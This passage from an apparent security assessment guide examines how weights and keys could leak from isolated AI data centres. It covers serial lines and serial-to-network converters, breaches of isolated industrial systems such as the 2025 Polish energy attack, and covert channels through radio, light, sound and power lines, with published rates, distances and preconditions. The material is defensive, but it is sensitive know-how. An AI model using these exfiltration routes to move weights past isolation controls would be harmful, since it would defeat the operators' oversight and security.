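- Is it enabled? A setting in a menu is weaker evidence than a failed attempt to connect. For a fused debug port, the manufacturer should confirm in writing that it blew the fuses.
- What does it connect to? Someone has to follow each cable to its far end and check for wireless links. "The management network" is not a full answer until the assessor knows what else that network connects to.
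- Who may use it? The answer should name people and companies, and include default accounts, programs with stored passwords, outside contractors and anyone who can authorise debugging.
- Does anyone log its use? An attacker who takes over a controller may be able to erase its log, so a separate machine needs to receive a copy as events happen, and somebody has to read it. A debug port may leave no electronic record at all, in which case the operator has to rely on repair records and numbered seals.

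If nobody can answer one of the first three questions, the assessor should assume that the interface is present, enabled and connected until someone shows otherwise.

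## Checking serial lines and their links to networks

Serial lines are the hardest interfaces to trace because so many of them lie outside the server racks. Power meters, backup generators, battery systems, chillers and pumps often report over serial lines, as do some fire alarm panels and older network switches. Electricians and cooling contractors usually install the lines for building equipment, so these lines may appear on the building's drawings but not on the network team's.

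A serial line between a power meter and its display can't leak model weights, because neither device holds them. The line becomes a concern if a device at one end also connects to the AI servers, such as a monitoring computer that reads both rack temperatures and the state of the chillers. It is also a concern if a false reading or command could interrupt cooling or power.

### Why engineers trusted serial lines

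Engineers had good reasons to think serial lines were safe. A typical line joins two devices or a short string of them, so an attacker has to reach one of those devices or the cable. The lines are also slow, and their messages are "non-routable", meaning they lack the network addresses a router would need to forward them.

In *Crain Sistrunk and applications to NERC regulation development*, Toecker (2013) draws on his work at about 38 power-industry sites. He thinks the people who first wrote security rules for the power grid were right to worry less about serial lines. At the time, power companies were building badly designed networks, and worms such as Blaster and SQL Slammer were spreading between Windows computers. Those worms could not spread over a plain serial line. But the industry then went from judging serial lines low-risk to exempting them entirely, and Toecker recalls hearing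 at least one person call an attack on a control centre from a remote site "impossible".

### What Project Robus found

Software that reads a serial line has to work out where each message begins, how long it is and what it means. If that software has a bug, a malformed message may crash the device, whichever kind of cable it came over. In 2013 and 2014, Adam Crain and Chris Sistrunk looked for such bugs in products that use DNP3, a protocol (a set of rules for messages) common in the US power grid. Their study, Project Robus, used a fuzzer, a program that sends deliberately malformed messages to see what breaks.

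DNP3 passes each message through the same three layers of software on a serial line as on a network, so an attacker can often reach the same flaw through either one. Crain and Bratus (2015), in *Bolt-On Security Extensions for Industrial Control System Protocols*, report that nearly all the products they cover were vulnerable to certain malformed messages. A single message could crash the receiving program or trap it in an endless loop. With many vendors' products, a message broadcast to every device on the line was enough, so the attacker didn't need to know how the operator had set up the link.

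More than 80 percent of the flaws were in the layer that interprets what a message means. The DNP3 specification has hundreds of pages on this layer, compared with 21 and seven on the two simpler layers. The fuzzer did not cover some of the most complicated optional features, so Crain and Bratus expect more flaws remain in them.

According to CISA's *DNP3 Implementation Vulnerability (Update B)*, the fault was in vendors' software, not in DNP3 itself. Some of that software was a third-party component used in other packages, so products from different makers can share a flaw.

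Robus also showed that an attack could travel from a remote device to the control centre. Most security work had focused on attacks in the opposite direction. At a data centre, the equivalent would be a generator controller crashing the computer that monitors power for the whole site. The generator may be in a yard that is easier to break into than the control room.

A serial line still makes such an attack harder. CISA's *Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories Improper Input Validation* describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit over a network, but exploiting it over a serial line required physical access to the control station. Chemical Facility Security News (2013) reports that a flaw in one product received official severity scores of 7.1 out of 10 over a network and 4.7 over a serial line. The network score was higher because an attacker could reach the product remotely.

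The failures Crain and Bratus describe are mostly crashes and endless loops. They say attackers can sometimes use memory errors to take control of a program, but Robus is not evidence that anyone has moved secrets out over a serial line. Vendors have had more than ten years to fix the flaws, but industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, so an assessor should ask whether anyone installed the fixes.

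Even software without mistakes may obey a forged command. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Grid Communications Infrastructure* (2025) points out that DNP3 and Modbus, another common industrial protocol, normally don't encrypt messages or check who sent them. DNP3 later gained such a check, but it is optional for 13 of the 34 message types. Crain and Bratus argue that the addition made the software more complicated and is likely to produce new bugs.

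### What a converter adds

A serial-to-network converter removes much of the protection a serial line gets from connecting only two devices. Anyone who can reach the converter over the network may be able to reach the equipment behind it. The converter is also a computer, with its own firmware, passwords and usually a settings page.

Forescout's *BRIDGE:BREAK* (2026) announced a study of these devices in April. Forescout sells network security products, so it benefits when customers worry about equipment they have overlooked. Its researchers automatically analyzed firmware from five major vendors. On average, each firmware image contained 2,255 known flaws in the Linux operating system and 212 in other open-source components. Attack code was publicly available for an average of 89 flaws per image. These averages show that the firmware was old, but they probably overstate the danger because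 some flaws may be in features a converter never uses.

The researchers then examined three products by hand and found 22 new flaws, eight in Lantronix converters and 14 in a Silex converter. (SecurityWeek's *Serial-to-IP Converter Flaws Expose OT and Healthcare Systems to Hacking* gives the total as 20.) Some of the flaws let an attacker run code on the converter or take it over, sometimes without logging in. Another, a signing key built into the firmware, could let an attacker pass off altered firmware as genuine.

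Two of the products show what an assessor might find in a data centre. The Lantronix EDS5000 fits in a rack and serves up to 32 serial lines, so one compromised unit could affect a lot of equipment. The Silex SD330-AC can connect by cable or wirelessly. If its wireless link reaches an outside network, the device breaks the air gap even without any flaws.

In its laboratory, Forescout connected a serial thermometer to a monitoring program through a converter. The room stayed at about 24 °C, but after the researchers took over the converter, the program showed the temperature swinging between −40 °C and +40 °C. An attacker could also make a changing temperature look steady, which in a data centre might hide a cooling failure. The test used a simple display and one thermometer, and a cooling system with several independent sensors would be harder to fool.

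SecurityWeek reports that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, lists nearly 20,000 exposed converters. Forescout cautions that owners often expose them by accident and that an exposed converter does not necessarily have the new flaws. Forescout's attack scenario begins with a break-in through an internet-facing device such as a router or firewall. A properly isolated site shouldn't have one, but a contractor's laptop or a maintenance link to the cooling system could give an attacker the same opening. Attackers have already targeted converters in Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and in Poland's in 2025.

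Lantronix and Silex have released fixes. Forescout's other advice is largely the same as for management controllers, and includes setting new passwords and putting the converters on a separate network. On that network, each converter should communicate only with its serial equipment and the computers that need the data, so unusual traffic ought to be fairly easy to spot.

### How power-grid rules treated serial lines

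The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the CIP standards, which are mandatory security rules for the power grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them. The rules apply to power companies, not data centres, but they are a long-running test of what happens when security requirements depend on whether a link is routable.

Early versions of the rules partly covered serial lines. Alrich (2014) quotes NERC guidance from 2010 under which serial equipment could count as critical if it communicated with the outside through a routable connection. Parker (2013), in *NERC CIP ESP gaps non routable holes in the security perimeter*, says companies also had to control, or at least declare, every point where data crossed the security perimeter, even over a non-routable link. He called version 5, which dropped this requirement, a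 step backwards.

Project Robus gave the critics a concrete example. Tofino Security's *DNP3 Vulnerabilities Part 1 of 2* warned that an attack on a control station could disable a whole system, while an attack on a substation might disable only that site. The attacks also worked over the serial links that the rules exempted. Tofino sold industrial firewalls, so it stood to gain from stricter rules, but its technical point was sound. Three years later, Control Global's *The NERC CIPs continue to expose the grid to significant cyber vulnerabilities* (2016) still listed serial communication among the main gaps.

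There were practical reasons for exempting many of these links from the rules. Many ran over lines leased from telephone companies, which FERC does not regulate. *Someone elses problem* (2013) accepts that power companies often had no control over those networks and would have had to renegotiate contracts, but objects that the exemption removed many potentially critical links from the rules without requiring any other protection. Verve Industrial, a security vendor, says that many of the required controls make no sense for serial equipment, but also that any communication path is a weak spot that somebody should manage.

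A serial link may run over a shared network for part of its route. *CIP-003-7 Supplemental Material* gives an example for lower-risk sites in which a serial link crosses a wide-area network in an isolated channel. The same network may also carry routable traffic, yet the rules require no electronic access controls on the serial link. An assessor who finds a serial port at each end of a connection therefore still has to check what lies between them.

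In 2023, the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell asked NERC to clarify when converters count as critical equipment. It argued that a compromised converter could threaten a control centre because it gathers serial traffic from many substations. Bennett (2025), writing as chair of NERC's standards committee, told the firm that the committee had rejected the request because the request did not define the risk clearly enough and lacked industry support. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* explains that a company may class a converter as critical but does not have to.

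The newest version of the rules closes part of the gap. Under NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-005-8* (2024), anyone who logs in remotely to serial equipment through a converter must go through a separate, protected computer. They must prove their identity in more than one way, and the company must protect the session from eavesdropping and tampering. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved the change in March, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). Companies can adopt it earlier.

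The new requirement applies to people logging in, so it does not cover a computer that automatically collects readings through a converter. It also still does not cover leased serial circuits that carry only non-routable traffic. A better rule for an AI data centre would be based on what someone could do through the link, whether or not its messages are routable.

FERC also dealt with old equipment that cannot meet a requirement. Companies used to need approval for each exception, but the new rules let them decide for themselves that a device cannot comply and choose another safeguard. FERC accepted this on condition that companies report their exceptions and NERC sets clear criteria for them. Industry groups cited door control panels, which data centres also have, as equipment that needs exceptions. An operator of an isolated site could keep a similar list of exceptions and have somebody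 outside the facilities team check it.

### When a serial line is still a good barrier

The case for serial lines is strongest when the messages have a fixed format. Crain and Bratus found far fewer flaws in the simpler layers of DNP3, and they sum up their results as "less is more". They prefer protocols in which the type of message completely determines what data follows, since software then has fewer possibilities to check. This is an argument for simple formats, which a network can also use, but a plain serial line also carries no unrelated traffic, so an inspector has less to examine.

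Suppose a cooling unit sends a 20-byte reading every ten seconds. A small checking device on the line could reject any message that has the wrong length, contains an impossible temperature or arrives too soon. Compared with about 92,000 bits per second for a switch console, these checks would limit the line to 16. Even 1 percent of that capacity could carry a 256-bit key in under half an hour, so the unit should have no access to keys.

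This argument does not apply to the switch consoles, which accept and display almost any text. Inspection may also take more work than the simple format suggests. NERC notes that products for detecting malicious traffic mostly work on ordinary network traffic, so an operator might need specialised equipment for a serial line.

Besides tracing each line and opening the cabinets along it, the assessor should read the maintenance contracts. Idaho National Laboratory reports that vendors of grid equipment often make permanent remote access a condition of the warranty. Some power companies discovered only after switching equipment on that it was sending data to outside servers. Some contracts may bar the customer from cutting the connection even during an attack, so the operator of an isolated site needs to settle those terms before buying a generator or chiller.

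## What breaches of isolated industrial systems show

Poland's grid operators typically require wind and solar farms to communicate with them over serial links, so that someone who breaks into a farm will find it harder to attack the operator's own network. On 29 December 2025, attackers who had broken into at least 30 such farms sabotaged equipment there. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national teams for handling cyberattacks, describes the damage at the farms and at a large heating plant. A smaller heating plant also broke down that morning, and investigators took more than three months to establish that the attackers had reached it through one of the wind farms.

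CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the attackers' route. The wind farm communicated with the grid operator through a cellular router, which connects equipment to the mobile-phone network. A serial line connected the router to the farm's control equipment, as the grid operator required. But no requirement covered the router's administrative interface, which engineers use to change its settings. That interface was on the farm's local network, where the attackers already controlled the firewall.

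The router's SIM card connected it to a private APN, a private network that the grid operator managed over the mobile-phone system. The attackers used the administrative interface to get onto this network, where a misconfiguration let any device connect to any other. One device was an industrial controller, a small computer that runs machinery, at the smaller heating plant. It still had its factory password and could reach the plant's other control systems. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used a private mobile network in this way.

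The serial requirement may still have protected the grid operator's own control system, since CERT Polska reports no intrusion there. But it covered only one cable and ignored the other connections on the device at the end of it. When an assessor finds a serial line at an isolated site, it is worth checking what other sockets and radios the devices at both ends have.

### The damage and the investigation

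The attackers shut down the smaller plant's steam turbine and water treatment system, which interrupted its production of heat and electricity. They also locked staff out of seven serial-to-network converters and three network switches. Staff restored the plant's controllers from backups quickly enough that none of the 50,000 residents it serves lost heat. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged control units and disabled converters that still had their factory passwords. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity.

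Contractors were doing maintenance at the smaller plant that morning, so its managers assumed that one of them had made a mistake. They reported the breakdown to CERT Polska only to keep it informed. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day. If the attackers had hit only this plant, the managers might have gone on blaming the contractors.

The evidence was poor. The attackers had wrecked the controller they came in through, and a laboratory could recover nothing from it. The plant's staff then unintentionally destroyed more evidence by resetting other controllers to their factory settings, which shortened the outage but erased the logs. They began these repairs at about 7:30, but the attackers remained in the network until after 10.

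Investigators therefore had to work backwards from the damage, testing one explanation after another. They first thought that someone had accidentally exposed the controller to the internet, but a check of Polish internet addresses ruled this out. The mobile-phone company's logs helped them trace the route, as did the router's login record, which survived a factory reset only because the router ran an older version of its software.

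An AI data centre could prepare for this by keeping spare controllers. Staff could then swap out a suspect one and save it for investigators instead of resetting it.

CERT Polska advises companies to treat a private mobile network as untrusted, and to trust it no more than the internet if they can't check its security. Devices on the network should be able to connect to one another only when there is a good reason, and only listed connections should pass between the network and the control equipment. CERT Polska also recommends watching for unusual traffic, collecting the routers' logs centrally, making administrative interfaces unreachable from the private network, and including the network in security tests. Companies should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

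CERT Polska found that the misconfiguration was common among the Polish companies it surveyed, and believes the same is true in other countries. An air-gapped AI site shouldn't have a cellular router, but a large data centre may have its own substation, and the grid operator may want a link to it. The assessor should ask who supplies the equipment for that link and who can log in to it.

### Other breaches, by the path that crossed the gap

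Each of the Polish farms had a remote-access service open to the internet, so none was air-gapped. Several other well-known isolation failures also involved networks with an outside connection. These cases are still useful to an assessor because the people in charge often didn't know about the connection or didn't think it mattered.

| Case | Path in | Result | Time inside before anyone noticed |
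|---|---|---|---|
| Worcester airport, 1997 | Maintenance modem | Control tower lost its telephones | Noticed almost at once |
| Davis-Besse nuclear plant, 2003 | Contractor's network link | Safety display failed | Hours |
| agent.btz, 2008 | USB drive | Malware spread through US military networks | Unclear |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Removable drives | Damaged uranium centrifuges | About a year |
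| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Remote access with stolen passwords | About 225,000 customers lost power | More than six months |
| GoldenJackal, 2019–2024 | USB drives | Spying on an embassy and a government body | More than three years for the earliest attack |
| Japanese army, 2024–2025 | USB drive | No theft found | About ten months |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | Router's administrative interface | Turbine shut down | 11 days |

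In Worcester, Massachusetts, a teenager dialled into a telephone company's computer through a maintenance modem and disabled the computer. The airport's control tower lost its telephone service for about six hours, and pilots lost the radio signal that switched on the runway lights as they approached. The modem was slower than the serial console on a modern switch, but shutting something down takes only a few commands. The modem belonged to the telephone company, so an inventory of the airport's own equipment would have missed it.

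SQL Slammer, one of the worms that made power engineers prefer serial lines, entered the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's line that bypassed the firewall that would have blocked it. The worm's traffic overloaded the plant's network, and operators lost a safety display for nearly five hours. Nobody was in danger, because the reactor had been out of service for months and the display had an analogue backup. The worm had not been aimed at the plant. It was only 376 bytes long, which shows that a very small amount of incoming data can do harm.

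In Ukraine, attackers used stolen passwords to log in to the power companies' networks and open circuit breakers. They then overwrote the firmware of serial-to-network converters at the substations, so control rooms could no longer send commands to the equipment behind them. Crews had to drive to the substations and switch the power back on by hand. Losing the converters slowed recovery, although the attackers had not got in through them. In Poland ten years later, attackers achieved something similar by changing converters' passwords and network addresses. A site that runs its cooling through converters needs spares, and staff who can operate the cooling without them.

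The remaining cases in the table involved removable media. In a conference talk, Guri (2018) describes the agent.btz infection. Someone left an infected USB drive in the car park of a US base in the Middle East, and it was plugged into a laptop attached to a military network. The malware spread unnoticed to classified and unclassified networks, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it.

Stuxnet sabotaged the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing their speed, while showing the operators normal readings. Infected drives probably carried it in from the computers of outside contractors. Its developers had written the sabotage instructions in advance, so it could run without contacting them, and a cap on outbound traffic would not have stopped it.

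### ESET's study of malware built for air gaps

The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware frameworks publicly known at the time to attack air-gapped networks, including Stuxnet and agent.btz. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together. All 17 targeted Windows computers and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. All were built for spying, and at least one could also carry out sabotage.

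Most of the frameworks depended on an infected, internet-connected computer. When an employee used the same drive on that computer and on an isolated one, the malware travelled with the drive. The rest seem to have needed an accomplice at the site. In about half of the frameworks, data could only travel out to the attacker, who therefore could not send new commands. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcuts or the Windows feature that starts programs automatically from a drive.

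ESET found no confirmed case of attackers crossing an air gap with sound, light or radio, although researchers have shown in laboratories that such covert channels can work. It therefore advises defenders to deal with USB drives first. That priority is sensible, but the absence of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that the other techniques are safe to ignore, and it is almost no evidence about consoles and management ports.

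ESET's study counted a framework as malware for air gaps only if it communicated with the isolated system through an "offline, covert" mechanism. Malware that sent data out through a forgotten modem, or a management port cabled to the office network, would be using an ordinary connection and would not meet this definition. The study therefore compares USB drives only with physical effects such as radio and sound, and an assessor can't use it to estimate how often attackers use a drive instead of a forgotten cable.

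The sample is also small. If one framework in ten used something other than a USB drive, a random sample of 17 would still contain only USB frameworks about 17 percent of the time (0.9¹⁷). These 17 were not a random sample, since they include only frameworks that somebody found or leaked. ESET knew three of them only from documents in the Vault 7 leak.

ESET's main advice is to remove or disable the USB ports on isolated computers. Where that isn't practical, it advises leaving working ports only on the machines that need them and cleaning every drive before it is plugged in. ESET also recommends stopping computers from running programs directly from a drive, inspecting isolated systems regularly and keeping email away from connected computers. Malicious emails are a common way to infect those computers.

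### Cases since 2021

ESET reported in 2024 on GoldenJackal, a group that spies on governments and diplomats. Its tools had been on the computers of a South Asian embassy in Belarus since at least August 2019, and ESET found more of them at a government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. In both places the group targeted air-gapped systems, using USB drives to carry programs in and information out. The group had built two separate toolsets for air-gapped systems in five years, which ESET considers unusual.

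ESET never discovered how the group first got into either organisation, and it didn't find every part of the malware. In the embassy case, ESET inferred that some program must have copied files from the isolated computer to the drive, but never saw that program. Even years of detailed study by a security company may therefore not reveal the whole route.

Japan's army has since had a less serious case. 三村 (2026), in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明*, summarises the findings the army published that September. Staff at a regional headquarters in Itami had used an infected USB drive since April 2024, including on systems isolated from the internet. Army rules banned personal drives and required a virus check at every use, but a staff member had brought this one in, the headquarters had registered it as official equipment, and nobody had done the checks.

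The infection came to light in February 2025 because a soldier noticed a computer running slowly, according to TechNews' *隨身碟藏中國病毒，日本自衛隊系統遭侵入一年未察覺* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei. The defence ministry called the malware an old type that copies itself but doesn't steal information. It found no sign that the malware had spread to connected systems or that any data had leaked. The army could not find out where the drive came from. Nikkei reported that the malware was Chinese, but the ministry has not confirmed this.

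The headquarters registered the drive while responding to the Noto Peninsula earthquake of 2024. People might be tempted to skip a check during a disaster. Staff at an AI data centre are likely to face the same temptation when a cooling failure stops an expensive training run and the contractor's laptop has the only copy of the repair software. The assessor should ask what staff did during the last emergency, because the written rules may cover only normal operations.

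SecurityWeek has also reported intrusions, which it links to Iran, at water facilities in at least a dozen US states in 2026. CISA responded by urging utilities to protect controllers exposed to the internet, so these attacks provide little evidence about isolation.

### Sabotage and theft

The industrial breaches disrupted equipment, which can take only a few incoming commands. Stealing a model requires an outgoing connection with enough capacity for the data. The industrial record is therefore good evidence that slow or neglected connections endanger power and cooling, but much weaker evidence that anyone could steal a model through them.

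The spying cases come closer to the theft of AI secrets, because GoldenJackal's tools and most of the frameworks in ESET's study were built to take files from isolated computers on USB drives that people carried. No thief in the published accounts described here took terabytes out of an isolated system, or used a serial line or a management port to get data out. But a USB drive is not a slow interface, and an ordinary portable one can hold a terabyte, the size of the model in the earlier calculations. A ban on drives therefore protects the weights as well as documents.

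Attackers may also steal first and do damage later. At the larger Polish heating plant, which serves nearly half a million customers, intruders explored the network and copied credentials between March and July 2025. Late in the year, intruders stole more passwords and the settings of several firewalls. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both intrusions. The attackers also took emails and files from cloud services, and were particularly interested in plans to modernise industrial networks.

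On 29 December the attackers tried to destroy the larger plant's data. Security software detected a program altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 computers. The attackers also opened a server's remote console, used it to start a different operating system, and overwrote parts of the disks. Management controllers provide the same kind of console, which the server's own security software can't reach.

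For an AI developer, the equivalent of those stolen plans would be cabling diagrams, lists of management addresses and maintenance schedules. Such files are often stored on ordinary office computers outside the air gap. They need protection even though they contain no model weights, because they would help an attacker find a connection that the assessor missed.

Sources disagree about who attacked Poland. SecurityWeek's *Novel Private APN Pivot Let Hackers Sabotage Second Polish Energy Facility* blames Sandworm, a group linked to the Russian government that has attacked Ukraine's power companies. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely matched those of another group, Static Tundra, and could not determine whether Sandworm took part. If CERT Polska is right, this was the first publicly described act of destruction by Static Tundra. An assessor should therefore be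 careful about assuming that a group known for stealing secrets won't sabotage the cooling system.

### Breaches that nobody has found

These cases are all public because someone recognised a breach and chose to disclose it. Sabotage is hard to miss because it can stop a turbine or cut power, while a successful theft may leave everything working normally. The public record therefore probably overrepresents sabotage relative to theft, perhaps by a lot.

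Security companies find much of the new malware they report through telemetry, the data their products send back from customers' computers. ESET points out that air-gapped systems send none, so malware there takes longer to discover. Several of the malware frameworks it studied had been active for years before anyone exposed them. Many of the most carefully isolated networks also belong to armies and intelligence agencies, which have good reasons to keep quiet about a breach.

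The lack of confirmed attacks through covert channels is weak evidence that none have happened. If each attack had a 2 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that none had become public after 34 attacks would be 0.98³⁴, or about 50 percent. The 2 percent is only an illustration, and the real number of attacks may well be zero. USB drives are cheaper than covert channels and carry far more data, so attackers have little reason to try anything harder while drives still work. They would no longer have this reason to avoid covert channels at a site that had really got rid of USB drives.

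The public record can also make air gaps look weaker than they are. The Ukrainian companies, Davis-Besse and the Polish wind farms all had network connections that a true air gap would have removed. When an air gap makes an attacker give up, there is usually nothing to report. Nobody knows how many attacks on isolated systems have failed, so the success rate is unknown.

### What applies to an AI data centre

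The most useful lesson for an AI data centre is that an organisation can be harmed through a connection it does not fully control. A telephone company owned the modem at Worcester, a contractor owned the line into Davis-Besse, and a grid operator managed the private network in Poland. An AI data centre also depends on outsiders, including an electricity company, a maker of cooling equipment and perhaps a landlord. The assessor needs to see their diagrams as well as the data centre operator's, and to ask each of them what else their equipment connects to.

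Isolated industrial sites and isolated AI sites use some of the same equipment, so old firmware, factory passwords and the converter flaws that Forescout published would matter at both.

The frequency of attacks on industrial systems is a less reliable guide to the risk for isolated AI systems. Substations at wind farms normally have no staff on site, and CERT Polska says that companies in the industry commonly reuse the same passwords at many of them. A data centre built for the most valuable models should have guards, a security team and far more money to spend on each connection, but it would also be a more attractive target. Better security would reduce the risk and the greater attraction would increase it, and we can't tell from the industrial cases which effect is larger.

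Much of the malware in ESET's study would not run on AI servers, which usually use Linux. But it could still infect administrators' laptops and building-management computers, which often run Windows and are the machines most likely to have a USB drive plugged into them.

Heating plants and AI data centres also have different options during an attack. The Polish plant was supplying heat in freezing weather, so its staff had good reason to restart it before they knew what was wrong. An AI developer that finds a strange device on its management network can stop the training run, disconnect the cable and take a week to investigate. This would be expensive, but it would not leave people without heat. The operator should decide in advance who has the authority to stop a run, since the engineer on duty overnight may be reluctant to halt one worth millions of dollars because of one odd pump reading.

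## Assessing leaks through sound, light, radio and power lines

A running computer always gives off some heat, noise and radio waves, which an operator can't eliminate as easily as unplugging a forgotten cable. The assessor has to check for both compromising emanations and covert channels, because a remedy for one does not always stop the other.

### From Lampson to the Orange Book

The idea of a covert channel dates from a time when many customers shared one large computer. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it wouldn't pass the data to the program's owner. He listed several possible leaks. The program might save the data in a file, or encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It might also vary its load on the machine, slowing other programs in a pattern that one of them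 could read. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel.

Lampson argued that, with a suitable code, even a tiny effect could carry a message reliably, though perhaps very slowly. Blocking the channel completely might mean slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses to hide its behaviour, which could be inefficient. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead.

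Twelve years later, the US Department of Defense (1985) issued the Orange Book, the security criteria that Gligor's manual explains. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls rates above 100 bits per second high and rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most environments. It also recommends that administrators be able, where possible, to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

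The figure of 100 came from the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device displayed it. This reasoning no longer works, because a switch console now runs at 115,200 bits per second and a leak at half that speed would still be serious. The limit of 1 bit per second allowed for the cost of redesigning systems. Neither figure was based on the size of a secret. A channel of one bit in ten seconds, just slow enough to fall outside the advice on auditing, would leak a 256-bit key in 43 minutes. The small message criterion, which is based on how long a particular secret takes to leak, is a better guide. The Orange Book limits apply to programs signalling to each other within one computer, so an assessor shouldn't treat them as limits for radio or light.

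### Serial cables and indicator lights

Old serial equipment can leak data without any malicious code. In 1990, experiments by Peter Smulders of Eindhoven University of Technology showed that an eavesdropper several metres away could sometimes pick up radio emissions from an RS-232 cable, a common type of serial cable, and decode the data. *EMR Threat of RS-232 Cables* (1996), a short notice about his paper, points out that the emissions can reveal passwords that never appear on a screen, and that shielded cables don't always prevent this.

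*Re: Soft Tempest* (Honig, 1998), a mailing-list post that reproduces Smulders's abstract, explains why even a slow line gives off radio waves. At only 2,400 bits per second, a line's voltage still jumps between levels in a fraction of a microsecond, and such sharp jumps produce emissions across a wide range of frequencies. According to the post, a failed attempt to intercept the data doesn't prove that a better-equipped eavesdropper would also fail. For an isolated site, the practical concern is any console cable that runs close to a wall, ceiling or floor with a stranger on the other side.

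Indicator lights can leak the same data. On some equipment, the light for transmitted data follows the signal on the line so closely that it flickers with every bit. People can't see the flicker, but a light sensor can detect it. In *Information Leakage from Optical Emanations*, Loughry and Umphress (2002) examined 164 lights on 39 devices and found that 14 of the devices (36 percent) had a light that revealed the data. They could read the data from at least 20 metres away, and recovered it without errors at speeds of up to 56,000 bits per second.

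The devices that leaked data through their indicator lights were mostly modems and other slow serial equipment, including a printer-sharing box and the serial ports of two routers. None of the local-network cards or disk drives did. Many network cards keep the light on for several milliseconds after each signal to make it easier to see, which also blurs the individual bits. The worst design was in an encryption device whose lights, according to its manual, were connected on the unencrypted side.

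Loughry and Umphress chose a varied set of devices, not a random sample, and the devices are now more than twenty years old. The 36 percent figure can't be used as an estimate for a modern data centre, but it is still a good reason to check the lights on console servers and serial-to-network converters. Covering the lights with black tape works, as does keeping the equipment out of sight of windows. A manufacturer can also make each flash last at least as long as one and a half bits or, more cautiously, a whole character. On a switch console, these times are about 13 and 87 microseconds, so a light that stays on for several milliseconds is safe from this kind of eavesdropping. Malicious code could still leak data by making the light blink in a pattern.

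### Radio emissions from AI chips

Model weights can also leak by radio, at least in a laboratory. A GPU's emissions vary slightly with the numbers it multiplies, so an eavesdropper who knows the inputs can test guesses about a weight against many recordings. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, tried this on a consumer graphics card running a billion-parameter language model. They detected signals related to the weights from a metre away, through glass.

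Turning those signals into a copy of the model is much harder. In their test at that distance, Horvath and colleagues assumed that the eavesdropper already knew seven neighbouring weights and needed only the eighth, which left 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked near the top of these candidates. They say that exploiting the leak from a distance is not yet practical and that extracting a whole model remains difficult, largely because of the computation needed for every weight.

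An eavesdropper may not need the whole model. Some companies adapt a public model with a method called LoRA, which changes only a small part of the weights, so a thief could target only that part. This wouldn't work if the developer's entire model were secret. But the recordings also showed how many tokens the model generated and how its delays grew when it handled more requests at once, so an eavesdropper who could never recover the weights might still learn when a system was busy.

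Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would prevent attacks from a distance. It would do much less against someone who can open the machine and place a probe on the chip. Their close-range attack on a smaller NVIDIA chip was more efficient than earlier methods, so the locked cabinets and supervised repairs that protect debug ports matter here too.

### Covert channels in published research

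*Soft Tempest* (Kuhn and Anderson, 1998) showed that software can control a computer's radio emissions. Malicious code can use this to transmit stolen data, and defenders can use it to display text in a form that leaks less. Researchers have since sent data through almost every physical effect a computer produces. *Mind The Gap* (2024), an overview by Guri, who developed many of these channels, covers sound, radio, magnetism, light, heat, vibration and electrical signals in power lines.

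Software-only channels cannot start an attack. The attacker must already have code running on the isolated system, and Guri's account puts this break-in first. Park, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks*, add that the receiver must be within range, that nothing must interfere with the signal, and that distance and speed are both limited in practice. The receiver also needs its own way to get the data to the attacker, either a connection to the outside or a person who carries it away.

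The following figures come from four studies. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) tested radio signals from computer memory. *LED-it-GO* (2017) and *xLED* (2017), both from Guri's research group, compare rates for sound, light and heat. The figures for magnetism, power lines and BitJabber, a faster memory channel, come from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI governance.

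| Medium | Published rate | Distance | Precondition, besides code inside | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory (RAMBO) | 100 to 1,000 bit/s | 7 m at the slow rate, 3 m at the fast one | Radio receiver nearby | Metal enclosure; no receivers within several metres |
| Radio from memory (BitJabber) | 300,000 bit/s; 100,000 through concrete | Point-blank; 15 cm of concrete | Radio receiver very close | Metal enclosure |
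| Sound from loudspeakers, fans or disks | 0.25 to 100 bit/s | Up to about 15 m | Microphone nearby | Remove loudspeakers; ban phones and watches; soundproofing |
| Disk activity light | Up to 4,000 bit/s | Line of sight | Camera or light sensor | Cover the light; block the view |
| Switch and router lights | 10 to 1,000 bit/s per light | Line of sight | Camera or light sensor | Cover the lights; block the view |
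| Heat | 1 to 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | Second computer alongside | Space between computers |
| Magnetic field | 5 to 40 bit/s | 12.5 cm to 1.5 m | Magnetic sensor nearby | Distance; no phones |
| Power line | 1,000 bit/s | Along the wiring | Receiver on the line | Power filter |

At RAMBO's top speed, one terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. Guri found that the signal became unreliable at 5,000 bits per second and above. BitJabber reached 300,000 bits per second using ordinary memory chips, so Guri's figure is not the limit for memory. At BitJabber's rate, the terabyte would take about ten months. However, the thief would need a receiver right beside the machine, and anyone who can leave one there for ten months could probably find an easier way to steal the model.

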